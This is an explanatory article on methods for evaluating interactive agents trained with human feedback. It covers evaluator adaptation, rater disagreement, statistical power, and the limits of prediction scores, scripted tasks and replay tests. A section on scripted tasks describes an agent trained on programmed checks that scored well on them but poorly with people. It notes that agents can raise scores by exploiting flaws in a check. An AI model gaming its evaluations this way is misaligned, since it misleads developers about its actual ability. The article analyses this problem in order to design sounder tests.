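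Giving every agent the same requests makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't keep their difficulty constant over time. Evaluators who know roughly what current robots can do will probably choose tasks to match, so a 60% success rate one year may not reflect the same ability as 60% the next.

### Disagreement and shifting standards

Playhouse scores varied between setters and between sessions with the same setter. Smith and colleagues found that ratings of single chatbots depended heavily on the day they collected them, perhaps because different crowdworkers were available, so they tested all four bots at the same time. An old score is therefore a poor baseline for a new agent, and more so because setters change as they get used to an agent.

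The 2020 Playroom study had several raters judge some of its recordings, which gives an idea of how much people disagree. On episodes with human solvers, 87.56% of individual verdicts matched the majority verdict. This figure overstates the agreement between raters, because each rater's verdict also counts towards the majority. If each episode had three raters, at least two would always match the majority, and 87.56% would mean that raters split on about 37% of episodes and that two raters picked at random would agree about 75% of the time.

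Agreement also depends on how common success is. Two raters who each marked a random 90% of episodes as successes would agree 82% of the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

Even a good kappa doesn't show that the verdicts are right. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), 50 people compared each pair of clips of a simulated figure learning to stand, walk or run. Kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round of feedback to 0.45 in the last. The researchers trained some agents on the majority verdicts and others on verdicts from a program that used the task's exact scoring rule. The agents trained on human verdicts did better than the others after the first round, when people barely agreed, but worse after the last.

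Keeping only the verdicts with the most agreement didn't help much either. For walking, an agent trained on the 100 pairs with the most agreement reached 56% of the score of an agent trained directly on the scoring rule, while one trained on 100 random pairs reached 87%. These people were watching clips rather than using an agent, but there is no obvious reason why agreement would be a better guide to accuracy in a live session.

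DeepMind checks the raters in its replay test by mixing in episodes with known answers. The raters average close to 90% accuracy on these episodes when successes and failures count equally. Live verdicts are harder to check this way because setters make up their own requests.

Some requests have no single right answer. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* describes raters disagreeing about shades of pink and off-white, and about how many objects were in a room when some were out of sight. Some raters rejected a row of potted plants because the plants were lying on their sides. A setter can say what she meant by "row", but she may then fail the agent for not knowing something she never told it. In a live session, the agent can ask her to clarify the request.

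### What "percent of human performance" means

People playing the solver also fail sometimes, even in live sessions. On the original replay test, they averaged about 73%, though experts could get close to 100%.

To find out why, the DeepMind team reviewed 100 human attempts at the replay scenarios that raters had marked as failures. In 25 of them, the player hadn't tried to do the task. Another 19 players were imprecise, 13 ran out of time and two had trouble with the controls. The other 41 failures came from the rating. Raters had mistakenly failed 11 successful attempts and been strict about 15 others, and the player's answer was ambiguous in the remaining 15. The proportions may be different in live sessions, but strict or mistaken verdicts would keep even a perfect solver below 100% there too.

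"Percent of human performance" is the agent's success rate divided by the human one. If the agent succeeds 89% of the time and people succeed 96% of the time, the agent is at 93% of human performance. Dividing by the human rate partly corrects for bad verdicts, since they lower both scores, but it makes the remaining gap look small. In this example, the agent fails nearly three times as often as people do (11% versus 4%).

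Readers can also easily mistake this figure for a success rate. The abstract of *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* gives the agent's success rate as 75%, but according to the results section, the agent succeeded 75% as often as humans did.

The figure also depends on which people set the baseline. An agent that scored 73% on the original replay test would match the average player but fall well short of an expert. In the tower-building test, the agent's score of 0.72 was 118% of the human score, but it still failed more than a quarter of the time. In live tests, if setters save their hardest requests for the most capable partners, human solvers may get harder requests than any agent does, which would make the human baseline too low and the agent's percentage too high.

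## Separating improvement in the agent from change in the evaluators

An agent's live score can rise between two tests because the agent has improved or because the people testing it have changed. They may have learned which wordings the agent understands, stopped asking for things it can't do, or shifted their idea of what counts as success. Evaluator adaptation is any such change in how people instruct, use or judge an agent as they gain experience with it. It is a serious problem for feedback-trained agents because people get a lot of practice with the agent while giving feedback.

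### Eleven rounds of CerealBar

In the game CerealBar, two players move around a 3D landscape and collect sets of three cards that differ in colour, shape and number. The leader sees the whole map and types instructions. The follower carries out the instructions but sees only what is ahead. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) had people play the leader and an agent play the follower.

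The agent first learned by imitation from 456 games between people. Leaders could then press a "good" or "bad" button at any moment while the agent was moving, or reboot it if it was going badly wrong. The software added up the presses between one action and the next, allowing 0.2 seconds for reaction time, and gave the action a reward of +1 or −1. Leaders gave no feedback on more than a third of actions, so an action without a reward took the reward of the next action that had one, up to eight actions later. After each round of games, the researchers retrained the agent from scratch on all the data so far.

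The experiment ran for 11 rounds, with 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions. After each round, raters watched animations of about 800 instructions and judged whether the agent had carried them out correctly. The researchers counted every rebooted instruction as a failure. For example, if raters approved 80% of the completed instructions and leaders rebooted 10% of all instructions, accuracy would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

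Accuracy rose from 66.7% in the first round to 82.1% in the last. The share of games after which leaders agreed that the follower had completed all its tasks also rose, from 27.7% to 59.8%. But only 108 people had qualified to play, an average of about 31 games per person, and by round 11 the leaders knew the game and the agent much better than in round 1.

### Bringing back the first agent

To find out how much this experience mattered, Suhr and Artzi brought back the first agent and ran it alongside the last one for another 571 games. They assigned the agents at random and didn't tell leaders which one they had. These were the accuracies:

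| | Leaders in round 1 | Leaders after round 11 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 66.7% | 70.4% |
| Last agent | No data | 83.6% |

The first agent was the same both times, so its gain of 3.7 points presumably came from the leaders adapting. The two agents in the right-hand column worked with the same pool of leaders at the same time, so the 13.2-point difference between them came from the agent. Adaptation therefore accounts for 22% of the combined 16.9 points. Suhr and Artzi put it at "roughly 20%". The 15.4-point improvement in the paper's abstract compares round 1 with round 11, so it includes some adaptation. The 13.2 points are a better estimate of what the training achieved.

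The 13.2-point difference is also much more certain than the 3.7 points. Raters judged about 400 instructions for the first agent in the final comparison. If the sample for the last agent was the same size and the judgments were independent, the margin of error on the 13.2 points is at most about 6 points, so the difference is well above zero. The margin on the 3.7 points is about 4 to 6 points, so adaptation could have contributed nothing or more than twice as much. The 3.7 points also come from comparing ratings made on two different dates. The raters came from the same pool of workers as the leaders, and if they had become more lenient over the months, ratings would have risen just as they would with better instructions.

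Suhr and Artzi also tested each round's agent on instructions recorded in earlier games between people. Because the instructions were already recorded, leaders' adaptation couldn't affect the results. The agent got full credit only if it collected the right cards and stopped in the right place. Its score rose from 39.7 to a peak of 46.4.

An earlier CerealBar study, *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (Kojima, Suhr and Artzi, 2021), reversed the roles, so that the system wrote the instructions and people followed them. It found no adaptation. People completed the intended task 44.8% of the time with the first system in round 1 and 45.1% with the same system in round 14, compared with 79.4% for the final system. Extra training time also explains little of the gain, since a copy of the first system that trained for longer on its original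 data reached only 49.6%. The two studies' results may differ because a leader can reword an unclear instruction but a follower can't.

*Continual adaptation for efficient machine communication* (2019) applied the same idea within a single session. The agent learned how its partner talked as they played, and its accuracy improved rapidly. A copy with frozen weights stayed only slightly above chance, which suggests that the people alone didn't produce the improvement.

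### How the leaders changed

The leaders' instructions stayed about the same length, averaging 8.6 tokens (words or parts of words), but their content changed:

| | Round 1 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that mention no card | 12.0% | 7.7% |
| Instructions for one card | 81.5% | 88.7% |
| Instructions for several cards | 6.5% | 3.7% |
| Instructions that mention a landmark, such as a tree or pond | 17.9% | 13.5% |
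| Follower's steps per set of cards | 14.8 | 15.3 |
| Leader's steps per set of cards | 10.0 | 8.9 |

Suhr and Artzi suggest that leaders moved away from instructions for several cards because these are hard and one mistake can lead to others. Instructions that mention no card may have become less common because they are inefficient. Leaders also left more of the walking to the agent. Some of these changes make the agent's job easier and others give it more to do, so it would be hard to predict from the instructions alone whether adaptation raises or lowers the score. Random assignment makes that prediction unnecessary, but leaders can still adjust their requests during a game to suit the agent they have, as Playhouse setters do.

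A second experiment compared five ways of training the agent. All five agents were available at the same time, and each played 200 games per round. Each worker cycled through the agents in their own random order, changing agents from game to game, so no agent regularly got people who were new or tired.

This mattered because some differences were small. In the fourth round, the agent trained without negative feedback scored 76.8%, compared with 81.0% for an otherwise identical agent that used it. That gap is about as big as the estimated effect of adaptation. If the researchers had tested one agent in the spring and the other in the summer, adaptation could have hidden the difference or created a false one.

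### When people adapt to a particular agent

The first table has no result for the last agent with inexperienced leaders, so splitting the improvement into 3.7 and 13.2 points requires assuming that experience helps both agents equally. But by the end, most of the leaders' recent practice was with later agents. If they had learned habits that suited those agents in particular, some of the 13.2 points would depend on having experienced leaders, and new users would see a smaller improvement.

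*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports an effect of this kind with image generators. The researchers randomly assigned 1,893 people to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that rewrote their prompts, without telling them which one. Each person had at least ten attempts to reproduce a target picture. A program scored the images' similarity to the target, and people with the standard DALL-E 3 averaged 0.0164 higher than people with DALL-E 2.

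The researchers then ran each group's prompts through the other group's model. Prompts written for DALL-E 2 scored 0.0084 higher on DALL-E 3, about half of the total improvement. The other half came from people writing longer and more detailed prompts for the better model. But those longer prompts raised DALL-E 2's score by only 0.0020, which could easily be chance.

The model's share of the improvement depends on which change comes first. Its share is 51% if the model changes first, but about 88% if the prompts do, because the prompts do little without a model that can use them. Both figures are valid ways to divide an improvement that needed both changes.

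A randomised live comparison measures the combined effect of each agent and whatever people learn to do with it during the test. This is usually what a developer wants to know, since real users will adapt too. The length of the test therefore matters, because ten minutes with a new agent may show less of its advantage than ten hours.

### What people expect from the agent

Evaluators may judge an agent differently if they know it's the new one. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 162 people each used one of six language models, after reading a description that was accurate, too flattering or not flattering enough. Before using the model, people who had read a flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an unflattering one. After three tasks, the gap had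 narrowed but not closed. Whether the model had met people's expectations predicted how their opinion of it changed, but how well they had done on the tasks did not.

The descriptions had no significant effect on the quality of the finished work, but the choice of model did. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores agreed only modestly with people's. The descriptions did affect how people worked. On the most open-ended task, inventing funny acronyms, people who expected a strong model sent more messages and gave more orders, while those who expected a weak one wrote longer messages and collaborated more. Hiding the agent's identity from raters who watch recordings later is therefore not enough, because the person in the recording may already have behaved differently.

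People can even see a benefit when there is no AI system. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told people that an AI system would adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them, but nothing was adjusted. In one of the two experiments, people rated their own performance higher when they believed they had this help, though their error rates did not differ significantly. A modest description may not prevent this effect, since *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023) found that it persisted even when the description was negative. It's safer to give both agents the same description.

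These studies mostly measured general impressions. Expectations are less likely to affect a setter's judgment of whether a cup is on the table. But many requests are less clear-cut, and a setter who expects a good agent may wait longer before giving up.

### Judging an agent against its recent behaviour

People also judge behaviour by comparing it with what they've just seen. In MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, people trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal as quickly as possible without crossing some green squares. In the first two attempts, the dog either walked straight through the green squares ("bad"), avoided them by a slow route ("alright") or took the best route ("good"). In the third attempt, every dog took the slow route. People rated the first step of this attempt on a scale from −50 to 50:

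| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with an action's advantage, the quantity that Amin and colleagues used to label their robot's movements:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is how well things should go if the agent takes action a in situation s and then continues as usual, and V(s) is how well they should go if it behaves as usual from the start. Say the green route is worth 0, the slow route 5 and the best route 8. The slow route then has an advantage of 5 − 0 = +5 for a dog that usually takes the green route, but 5 − 8 = −3 for a dog that usually takes the best route. So the same behaviour earns praise at first and criticism as the dog improves. The model doesn't fit perfectly, because a dog that always takes the slow route has an advantage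 of 0, but people rated it −18.3. They may have been punishing it for not learning.

The amount of praise people give during training is therefore a poor measure of progress. In CerealBar, the share of actions with positive feedback rose from 44.9% to 60.3%, but if leaders were also becoming more demanding, that increase would understate the agent's improvement.

People's standards also don't always move in the same direction. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had people review a system that was right 80% of the time in every round. People thought it became less accurate over three rounds when it was finding faces in photographs, but more accurate when it was sorting passages from textbooks. A developer therefore can't correct for changing standards by subtracting a fixed amount from later scores.

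In the photograph task, people who had to correct the system's mistakes thought it had changed for the worse, compared with people who only marked its answers right or wrong. Believing that the system was learning from them made no significant difference. The likely explanation is that correcting a mistake makes it more memorable. Someone who has spent weeks correcting an agent may therefore judge it differently from a new user.

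### Designing the comparison

Each part of a good comparison deals with a different one of these problems:

| Part of the design | Problem it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run both agents at the same time and assign them at random | Changes over time in the people, their requests or the software | Both agents must be ready at once |
| Don't reveal which agent is which | Expectations | The agents need the same interface and description, and people may still recognise them |
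| Keep an unchanged reference agent in every test | Scores from different dates aren't comparable | Some sessions go to an agent nobody plans to use |
| Have each evaluator try both agents, with half starting on each | Some evaluators are stricter, and people improve or tire as they go | Longer sessions, and the first agent can affect opinions of the second |
| Use evaluators who didn't give the training feedback | The agent may suit its trainers, and they may judge it differently | More recruitment and training, and more beginners' mistakes |

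Random assignment matters most, because without it there is no way to separate the agent's effect from everything else that changed. The reference agent shows whether a score of 80% means the same thing as it did last year, though it isn't needed to decide which of two agents is better today. Suhr and Artzi brought theirs back only at the end. Giving it a small share of the games in every round would have shown when the evaluators adapted.

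Balancing the order doesn't completely stop people from judging an agent against behaviour they saw recently. If a good agent looks better after a bad one, and a bad agent looks worse after a good one, both orders exaggerate the difference. Researchers can check for this by looking only at the first agent each person tried. This leaves half the data and loses the benefit of comparing agents within the same person, but if the gap is much smaller, contrast is probably inflating the main result.

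Researchers can check whether people recognised the agents by asking them at the end to guess which one they had. When researchers can't hide the agent's identity, Morabito and colleagues suggest measuring people's expectations and adjusting for them in the analysis.

CerealBar's final comparison had random assignment, hidden identities and a reference agent, but the leaders came from the group whose feedback had trained the agent. The result is good evidence that the agent improved for those people. Suhr and Artzi leave open what would happen with new users. The best test would include both groups, since a developer may care about both existing and new users.

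### How many judgments are enough

Many verdicts from a few people can give a false sense of precision. One setter may be strict and another lenient, so 77 verdicts from one setter contain less information than one verdict from each of 77 setters.

The *design effect* measures how much less. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, explain it for medical trials that recruit patients at several hospitals, and the same reasoning applies to evaluators. When each evaluator tests only one agent,

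design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of verdicts per evaluator and ρ (rho), the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from differences between evaluators. Dividing the number of verdicts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent verdicts that would be equally informative.

In the Playhouse, an agent receives about 7,700 verdicts from about 2,200 episodes. Suppose 100 setters each give 77 of these verdicts and ρ is 0.05. At an overall success rate of 89%, that value of ρ would mean that individual setters' success rates typically differ from the average by about 7 percentage points. The design effect would be 1 + 76 × 0.05 = 4.8, and the effective sample size would be 7,700 / 4.8, or about 1,600.

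The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n the effective sample size. It grows from about 0.7 points to about 1.5. Here is how it changes with more verdicts or more people:

| Verdicts | Setters | Design effect | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,700 | 7,700 | 1 | 7,700 | ±0.7 points |
| 7,700 | 100 | 4.8 | about 1,600 | ±1.5 points |
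| 15,400 | 100 | 8.65 | about 1,780 | ±1.5 points |
| 7,700 | 200 | about 2.9 | about 2,680 | ±1.2 points |

Doubling the number of verdicts from the same 100 people barely helps, because their effective sample size can't exceed 100 / 0.05 = 2,000 however many verdicts they give. Spreading the same number of verdicts over more people is much better.

The margin depends on ρ, and the value of ρ is a guess. With 100 setters, the margin would be 0.9 points if ρ were 0.01 and 2.0 points if it were 0.10. *Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome* cites a median of 0.01 in primary care studies, while 44% of the values from a set of surgical trials were above 0.05. Evaluators may differ more or less than hospitals do, so ρ is worth estimating from a small pilot.

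When every evaluator tests both agents equally often, a strict evaluator lowers both scores, so the difference between them is largely unaffected. Vierron and Giraudeau show that the design effect for this difference is then 1 − ρ, slightly less than 1.

Suppose two agents both succeed about 89% of the time, with 7,700 verdicts each and ρ = 0.05. If each agent has its own group of 100 setters, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 3.1 points. If the same 100 setters test both agents, it has the same chance of detecting a difference of about 1.4 points, for the same hours of play. The gain from sharing setters will be smaller if they disagree about which agent is better, for example because some mostly ask questions and others mostly ask for towers.

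After the test, researchers can use the data to measure how much results from the same group tend to be high or low together, instead of assuming a value for ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which do this. Miller's groups were sets of test questions about the same passage. On one reading test, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary one of 0.44. When two models answer the same questions, Miller also recommends comparing them question by question, which cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. This works for live tests too if both agents get the same request.

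A mixed-effects model can handle several of these issues at once. It is a regression that estimates how the chance of a "yes" depends on the agent, while adjusting for each evaluator's strictness. The model treats these adjustments as draws from a bell curve, so the adjustment for someone who has given only three verdicts stays close to the average, while the adjustment for someone who has given 300 depends mostly on their own record.

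Researchers can add terms to the statistical model for whether the agent came first or second and for the type of request. They can also let the difference between the agents vary from person to person, which shows whether nearly everyone found the new agent better or a few enthusiasts account for the result. But if every evaluator used the old agent in March and the new one in September, no model can separate the effect of the new agent from the effect of six months of practice.

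## Action-prediction scores and scripted tasks

Researchers rely heavily on two kinds of automatic test to evaluate an agent while it is still training. An action-prediction score measures how well the agent predicts what a person did next in a recording. In a scripted task, the agent acts on a programmed instruction and a program checks whether it succeeded. DeepMind used both throughout its Playroom and Playhouse studies, but either can rank a worse agent above a better one.

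### How an action-prediction score works

The test uses recordings of people that the developer kept out of training. At each step, the agent receives everything the human solver had seen up to then and assigns a probability to each action it could take. The software looks up the probability of the action the person took, then moves on to the next step of the recording, whatever the agent would have done. The score is the average logarithm of these probabilities over all N steps:

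score = (1/N) Σₜ ln π(aₜ | o₀, …, oₜ)

An agent that gave every human action a probability of 1 would get a perfect score of 0. An agent that gave each one a probability of 0.5 would score −0.69. The score is the behavioural cloning loss with the sign reversed, averaged over new recordings, so developers can compute it with little extra work. Papers often report it as "validation loss", where lower is better.

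The average counts every step equally, regardless of how much each one matters. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* gives the example of a T-shaped maze, where the turn at the junction is the only action that matters but barely affects the average. In the Playhouse, most steps involve no action. Players in the 2021 recordings were idle 69% of the time.

Here is an invented stretch of 20 steps in which a person does nothing for 19 steps and grasps a toy boat on the other one:

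| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of doing nothing, at each idle step | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Probability of grasping the boat, at the step where the person did | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Sum of logarithms for the 19 idle steps | −0.19 | −3.09 |
| Logarithm for the grasp | −3.00 | −0.51 |
| Action-prediction score | −0.16 | −0.18 |

Suppose agent A puts most of its remaining probability at the crucial step on walking past the boat. It would usually fail the task, but it gets a better score than agent B, which would usually succeed. Agent B's only fault is that it fidgets more while waiting, which a setter might not notice.

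### When worse predictors do better

The 2020 Playroom study, *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, found this kind of reversal in real agents. All of the agents in the table below learned by imitation, but two also practised in the Playroom, with rewards from a *discriminator*, a network trained to tell recordings of people from recordings of the agent. The reward was higher when the discriminator scored the agent's last second or so of play as more human. These two agents learned from acting, but they weren't feedback-trained, because no person judged them during training.

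| Training | Success rate | Prediction of human actions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 20.12% | Better |
| Imitation with extra training in recognising objects and matching words to images | 37.28% | Better |
| The same, plus practice with an agent as setter | 46.80% | Worse |
| The same, with recorded human setters in half of the practice episodes | 57.02% | Worse |

The success rates come from raters who watched recordings of the agents responding to replayed setters. Raters also scored live sessions, where the best agent's success rate was about the same, at 59.01%.

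About 17 points of the difference between 20.12% and 57.02% came from the extra training, so the effect of practice is better measured against the second agent in the table. Compared with that agent, practice raised the success rate by about 20 points but made predictions of what people did less accurate.

Both results can be true because there is usually more than one good way to do a task. Suppose people walking to a table go left or right around a chair equally often. An agent that gives each side a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69 on that choice, while an agent that has settled on going left, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, scores −1.52 on average, even though both reach the table. The discriminator received the solver's observations but not its key presses, so it rewarded the agent for reaching the situations that people reach, whether or not it pressed the same keys at the same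 moment.

Practice can also teach an agent to recover from its mistakes, which the prediction score doesn't measure. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers. In a 30-second task, at the Playroom agents' 15 steps per second, it would spend an average of about 88 of the 450 steps off course. If it recovered after one step, the average would be less than half a step. The two agents could have identical prediction scores, because each prediction starts from the human's recorded path, regardless of the agent's earlier mistakes.

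The agents that practised chose actions 15 times per second, while the pure imitators worked better at 30 and may have used that rate. This difference could explain some of the gap in prediction scores, but it wouldn't explain why the worse predictors succeeded more often.

The team found a similar problem within single training runs. In *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, it tested agents of several sizes both at the end of training and at the point where their validation loss was lowest. The agents from the lowest point did worse with live setters in every case, although the usual advice is to stop training there because a rising loss suggests that the model is memorising its training data. The loss combined several parts. The part for language started to rise early while the part for movement hardly rose at all, so stopping at the lowest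 total may have cut short the learning of movement.

### A robot that never started

Recordings of people also leave out some of the situations that agents get into. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained several policies to make a small robot arm pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Cowling measured how far each policy's predicted movements were from those in 25 held-out demonstrations, then compared these errors with the results of 930 attempts on the real arm.

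The type of policy with the lowest prediction error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. In 96% of its attempts, the arm never left its starting position. The demonstrations began with a short pause before the person moved the arm, so a policy that stays still predicts those frames correctly. The demonstrations also don't show what to do when the arm is stuck, because the person always moved eventually.

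Cowling then cut the pauses from the training data. Success rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70, although the new policies' prediction errors looked slightly worse.

The study covers only one task on one arm, and the room was darker during the attempts than during the demonstrations. The policies trained with the pauses started moving in 16 of 50 attempts in brighter light, compared with 2 of 50 in dim light, so the pauses weren't the only cause of the failures to start. The policies' errors are also hard to compare because some policies predicted much further ahead than others.

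Two pretrained models, SmolVLA and π0.5, did predict equally far ahead. After training on 200 demonstrations, they had almost the same prediction error (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of attempts and π0.5 in 73%. Counting only the attempts in which the arm moved, their success rates were 71% and 73%. The prediction error reflected how well the models handled the ball, but not how often SmolVLA failed to start moving.

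### How scripted tasks work

A scripted task avoids these problems by letting the agent act. The software generates a room, waits up to ten seconds, gives an instruction from a template and reads the result from the simulator. DeepMind wrote six of these tasks for the Playroom and later used the same six kinds in the Playhouse. The scores are from the 2020 study, and the best agent is the one that raters judged successful 57.02% of the time:

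| Task and template | What counts as success | People | Best agent | Agent without vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go: "Go near the X" | The agent gets within 1 metre of X in 30 seconds | 84% | 69% | 17% |
| Lift: "Lift an X" | The agent raises an X above 1 metre without picking up anything else first | 93% | 79% | 0% |
| Position: "Put an X near a Y" | Any X comes within 1 metre of any Y | 65% | 37% | 2% |
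| Colour: "What colour is the X" | The agent's first reply is on a list of accepted answers | 73% | 57% | 14% |
| Exist: "Is there an X in the room" | The first reply is the correct yes or no | 80% | 72% | 56% |
| Count: "How many X are there in the room" | The first reply is the correct number, from zero to five | 85% | 28% | 28% |

All the tasks except Go have a two-minute limit. The last column shows the scores of an agent without vision. That agent gets 56% on Exist, which makes the best agent's 72% less impressive, and the best agent's 28% on Count is no better than blind guessing.

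The check for Lift runs at every step:

1. If the agent has picked up something that isn't an X, end the episode with a score of 0.
2. If the agent has raised an X above 1 metre, end the episode with a score of 1.
3. If two minutes have passed, end the episode with a score of 0.

If an agent is asked to lift a teddy bear and holds it 90 centimetres off the floor, most people would say it had lifted the bear. The program requires one metre, so it waits for two minutes and records a failure. With a threshold of 80 centimetres, the same behaviour would pass. One metre would also be a strange requirement for lifting a table. The program even fails an agent that moves a ball out of the way to reach the bear.

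The check for Position can be too lenient. It passes the agent if the two objects are within a metre at any moment, so an agent could succeed by carrying a ball past the bed without putting it down. It would also pass the agent when the ball is inside the box, as in Google DeepMind's example.

These rules help explain why people scored only 80% on average across six very simple tasks. Raters had judged human solvers successful more than 90% of the time on more varied requests from other people. The software didn't tell players whether they had passed, and the researchers found that people's sense of when they had finished didn't always match the program's criteria. Someone might put a ball 1.2 metres from a bed and reasonably consider it near. Some of the failures were probably real mistakes, especially in counting, but the scores don't separate these from disagreements with the program's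 criteria.

Small errors in a check can make an agent look much better or worse without any change in its behaviour. When the team corrected its check for counting in 2021, scores changed by up to 30%.

### The agent that trained on the tests

In 2020, the scripted tasks identified good agents better than the prediction scores did. The best agent averaged 57% on the six tasks and the plain imitator averaged 28%, consistent with the raters' judgments. None of those agents had been trained on the checks, but *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an agent that was.

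Like the feedback-trained agent, this agent learned by imitation and reinforcement learning, but its reward came from the programmed checks for the six tasks instead of a model of human judgments. It did well on the six tasks and poorly on people's requests. The feedback-trained agent never received a reward from the checks, yet it beat the imitation-trained agent on all six tasks and on people's requests. The paper shows these scores in bar charts without printed values.

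The poor result on people's requests comes from the replay test, where raters judged recordings. The paper describes the agent as struggling when interacting with humans, but it doesn't report a live test of this agent. A live setter might have rephrased a request or switched to something easier, so the agent's live success rate could have been higher.

The 2022 paper lists all 162 requests in this test, and only about 30 closely match one of the six templates. Some of those describe the object in a way the templates never do. For example, one person asked the agent to lift a red object "which flies in the air". Other people asked agents to build towers, make a triangle out of books, throw a teddy bear out of the playroom, touch a red lamp with a blue one or eat two pieces of fruit.

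### Why a scripted score can mislead

An agent can do well on scripted tasks and badly with people for three different reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

*Narrow coverage* means that the test leaves out much of what people ask for. Even a perfect test of lifting doesn't measure whether the agent can build a tower or answer a question. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* describes a hypothetical agent that moves objects well but can't produce language, so it would do very well on a test of moving objects but fail at most conversations. Adding tasks would widen coverage, but each one takes considerable work, and developers can't tell in advance which new tasks will reflect human judgment.

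A *wrong success check* gives the wrong result on the task it is supposed to measure, as with the teddy bear at 90 centimetres. Adding more tasks doesn't help. The developer has to find and correct the error, for example by having raters watch recordings of the scripted tasks and looking at the episodes where the raters disagree with the program. Checks for customer-service agents can go wrong in the same way when an agent finds a good solution that the programmer didn't expect.

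*Optimisation against the test* happens when developers use a score to improve an agent and then use the same score to measure the improvement. A check can be a reasonable guide to an agent's general ability if the agent does well on it by becoming more capable overall. Once the agent trains on the check, it can raise its score by learning only those tasks, or by exploiting errors such as the one in the Position check. Choosing between agents by their scores causes a milder form of the same problem. In 2020, the team used the scripted tasks to decide which copy of each agent to keep and when to stop training it, so those scores are probably slightly too high. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping some tests out of both training and selection.

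More than one of these causes may have affected the agent trained on the checks. The researchers presume that it couldn't generalise to the variety of people's requests, which seems likely because so few of those requests resemble the six tasks. But the paper doesn't report how raters judged this agent's attempts at the scripted tasks, so it's unclear whether the agent had learned to do those tasks properly or had also learned to exploit the checks.

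The feedback-trained agent's scripted scores are more convincing because its reward came from judgments about many kinds of request. That reward did not specifically favour learning the one-metre rule, so the agent's higher score on Position probably means it got better at moving objects.

### What these metrics are good for

Both metrics are quick ways to find out that an agent is broken. A 0% score on Lift is enough to show that an agent has a serious problem, without 183 hours of live interaction. Prediction scores can show that training has stopped working or that a model is memorising its data. Cowling also recommends them for catching mistakes such as training on the wrong list of recordings.

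Action-prediction scores and scripted tasks are much less useful for choosing between good agents. Many of the better Playhouse agents had nearly the same action-prediction score. Across all the agents DeepMind compared, both metrics were only loosely correlated with live success.

Cowling considers prediction error a sound guide to when to stop training, but the study tried only fully trained policies on the robot, so it didn't test whether stopping at a different point would have produced a better robot. The Playhouse result is a reason for caution. The choice of error measure also matters. Three of the four types of robot policy learned by removing random noise that the software had added to demonstrations. For the two of these that the study tracked throughout training, the loss on this task rose to between two and five times its starting value, while the accuracy of their movements stayed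 about the same or improved. A developer who stopped when that loss was lowest would have stopped a tenth of the way through training.

Scripted tasks are also good for testing a single skill. In the 2020 study, the researchers tested whether an agent could combine a colour and an object it had never seen together. They removed all of the roughly 23,000 episodes containing an orange duck from the training data, but kept other orange objects and ducks of other colours. They asked the agent to lift an orange duck in rooms that also contained other ducks, and to name the colour of an orange duck. It did almost as well as an agent trained on all the data.

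The one-metre rule for lifting was as arbitrary here as before, but it applied equally to both agents, so it mattered less when comparing them.

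## Tests that replay recorded human interactions

Replay tests differ from scripted tasks in that they use requests people made of each other, and people judge the results. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* describes the Standardised Test Suite, a replay test DeepMind built for the Playhouse. The suite's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with live scores, higher than that of either automatic metric.

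### From a recording to a ranking

The researchers searched a month of recordings in which human setters had worked from prompts. They kept these recordings out of the agents' training data. They chose 16 categories of request and picked ten scenarios for each, using their own intuition to get a range of difficulty. The test then works like this:

1. The software replays the recording up to a chosen takeover point. The agent receives everything the human solver saw, but the software carries out the human's actions instead of the agent's.
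2. At the takeover point, the agent gets control of the avatar for a fixed time.
3. The software repeats this ten times per scenario, which gives 1,600 recordings for each agent.
4. A rater watches each recording and places one marker, at the first moment of success or failure.
5. The agent's score is the percentage of recordings marked as successes.

Until the takeover, the replay is much like an action-prediction test, because the agent is following a path that a person chose. After the takeover, the agent's situation depends on its own actions. The takeover might come when the setter gives the instruction, or later, such as when the human solver gets near the right shelf. A later takeover leaves the agent less to do.

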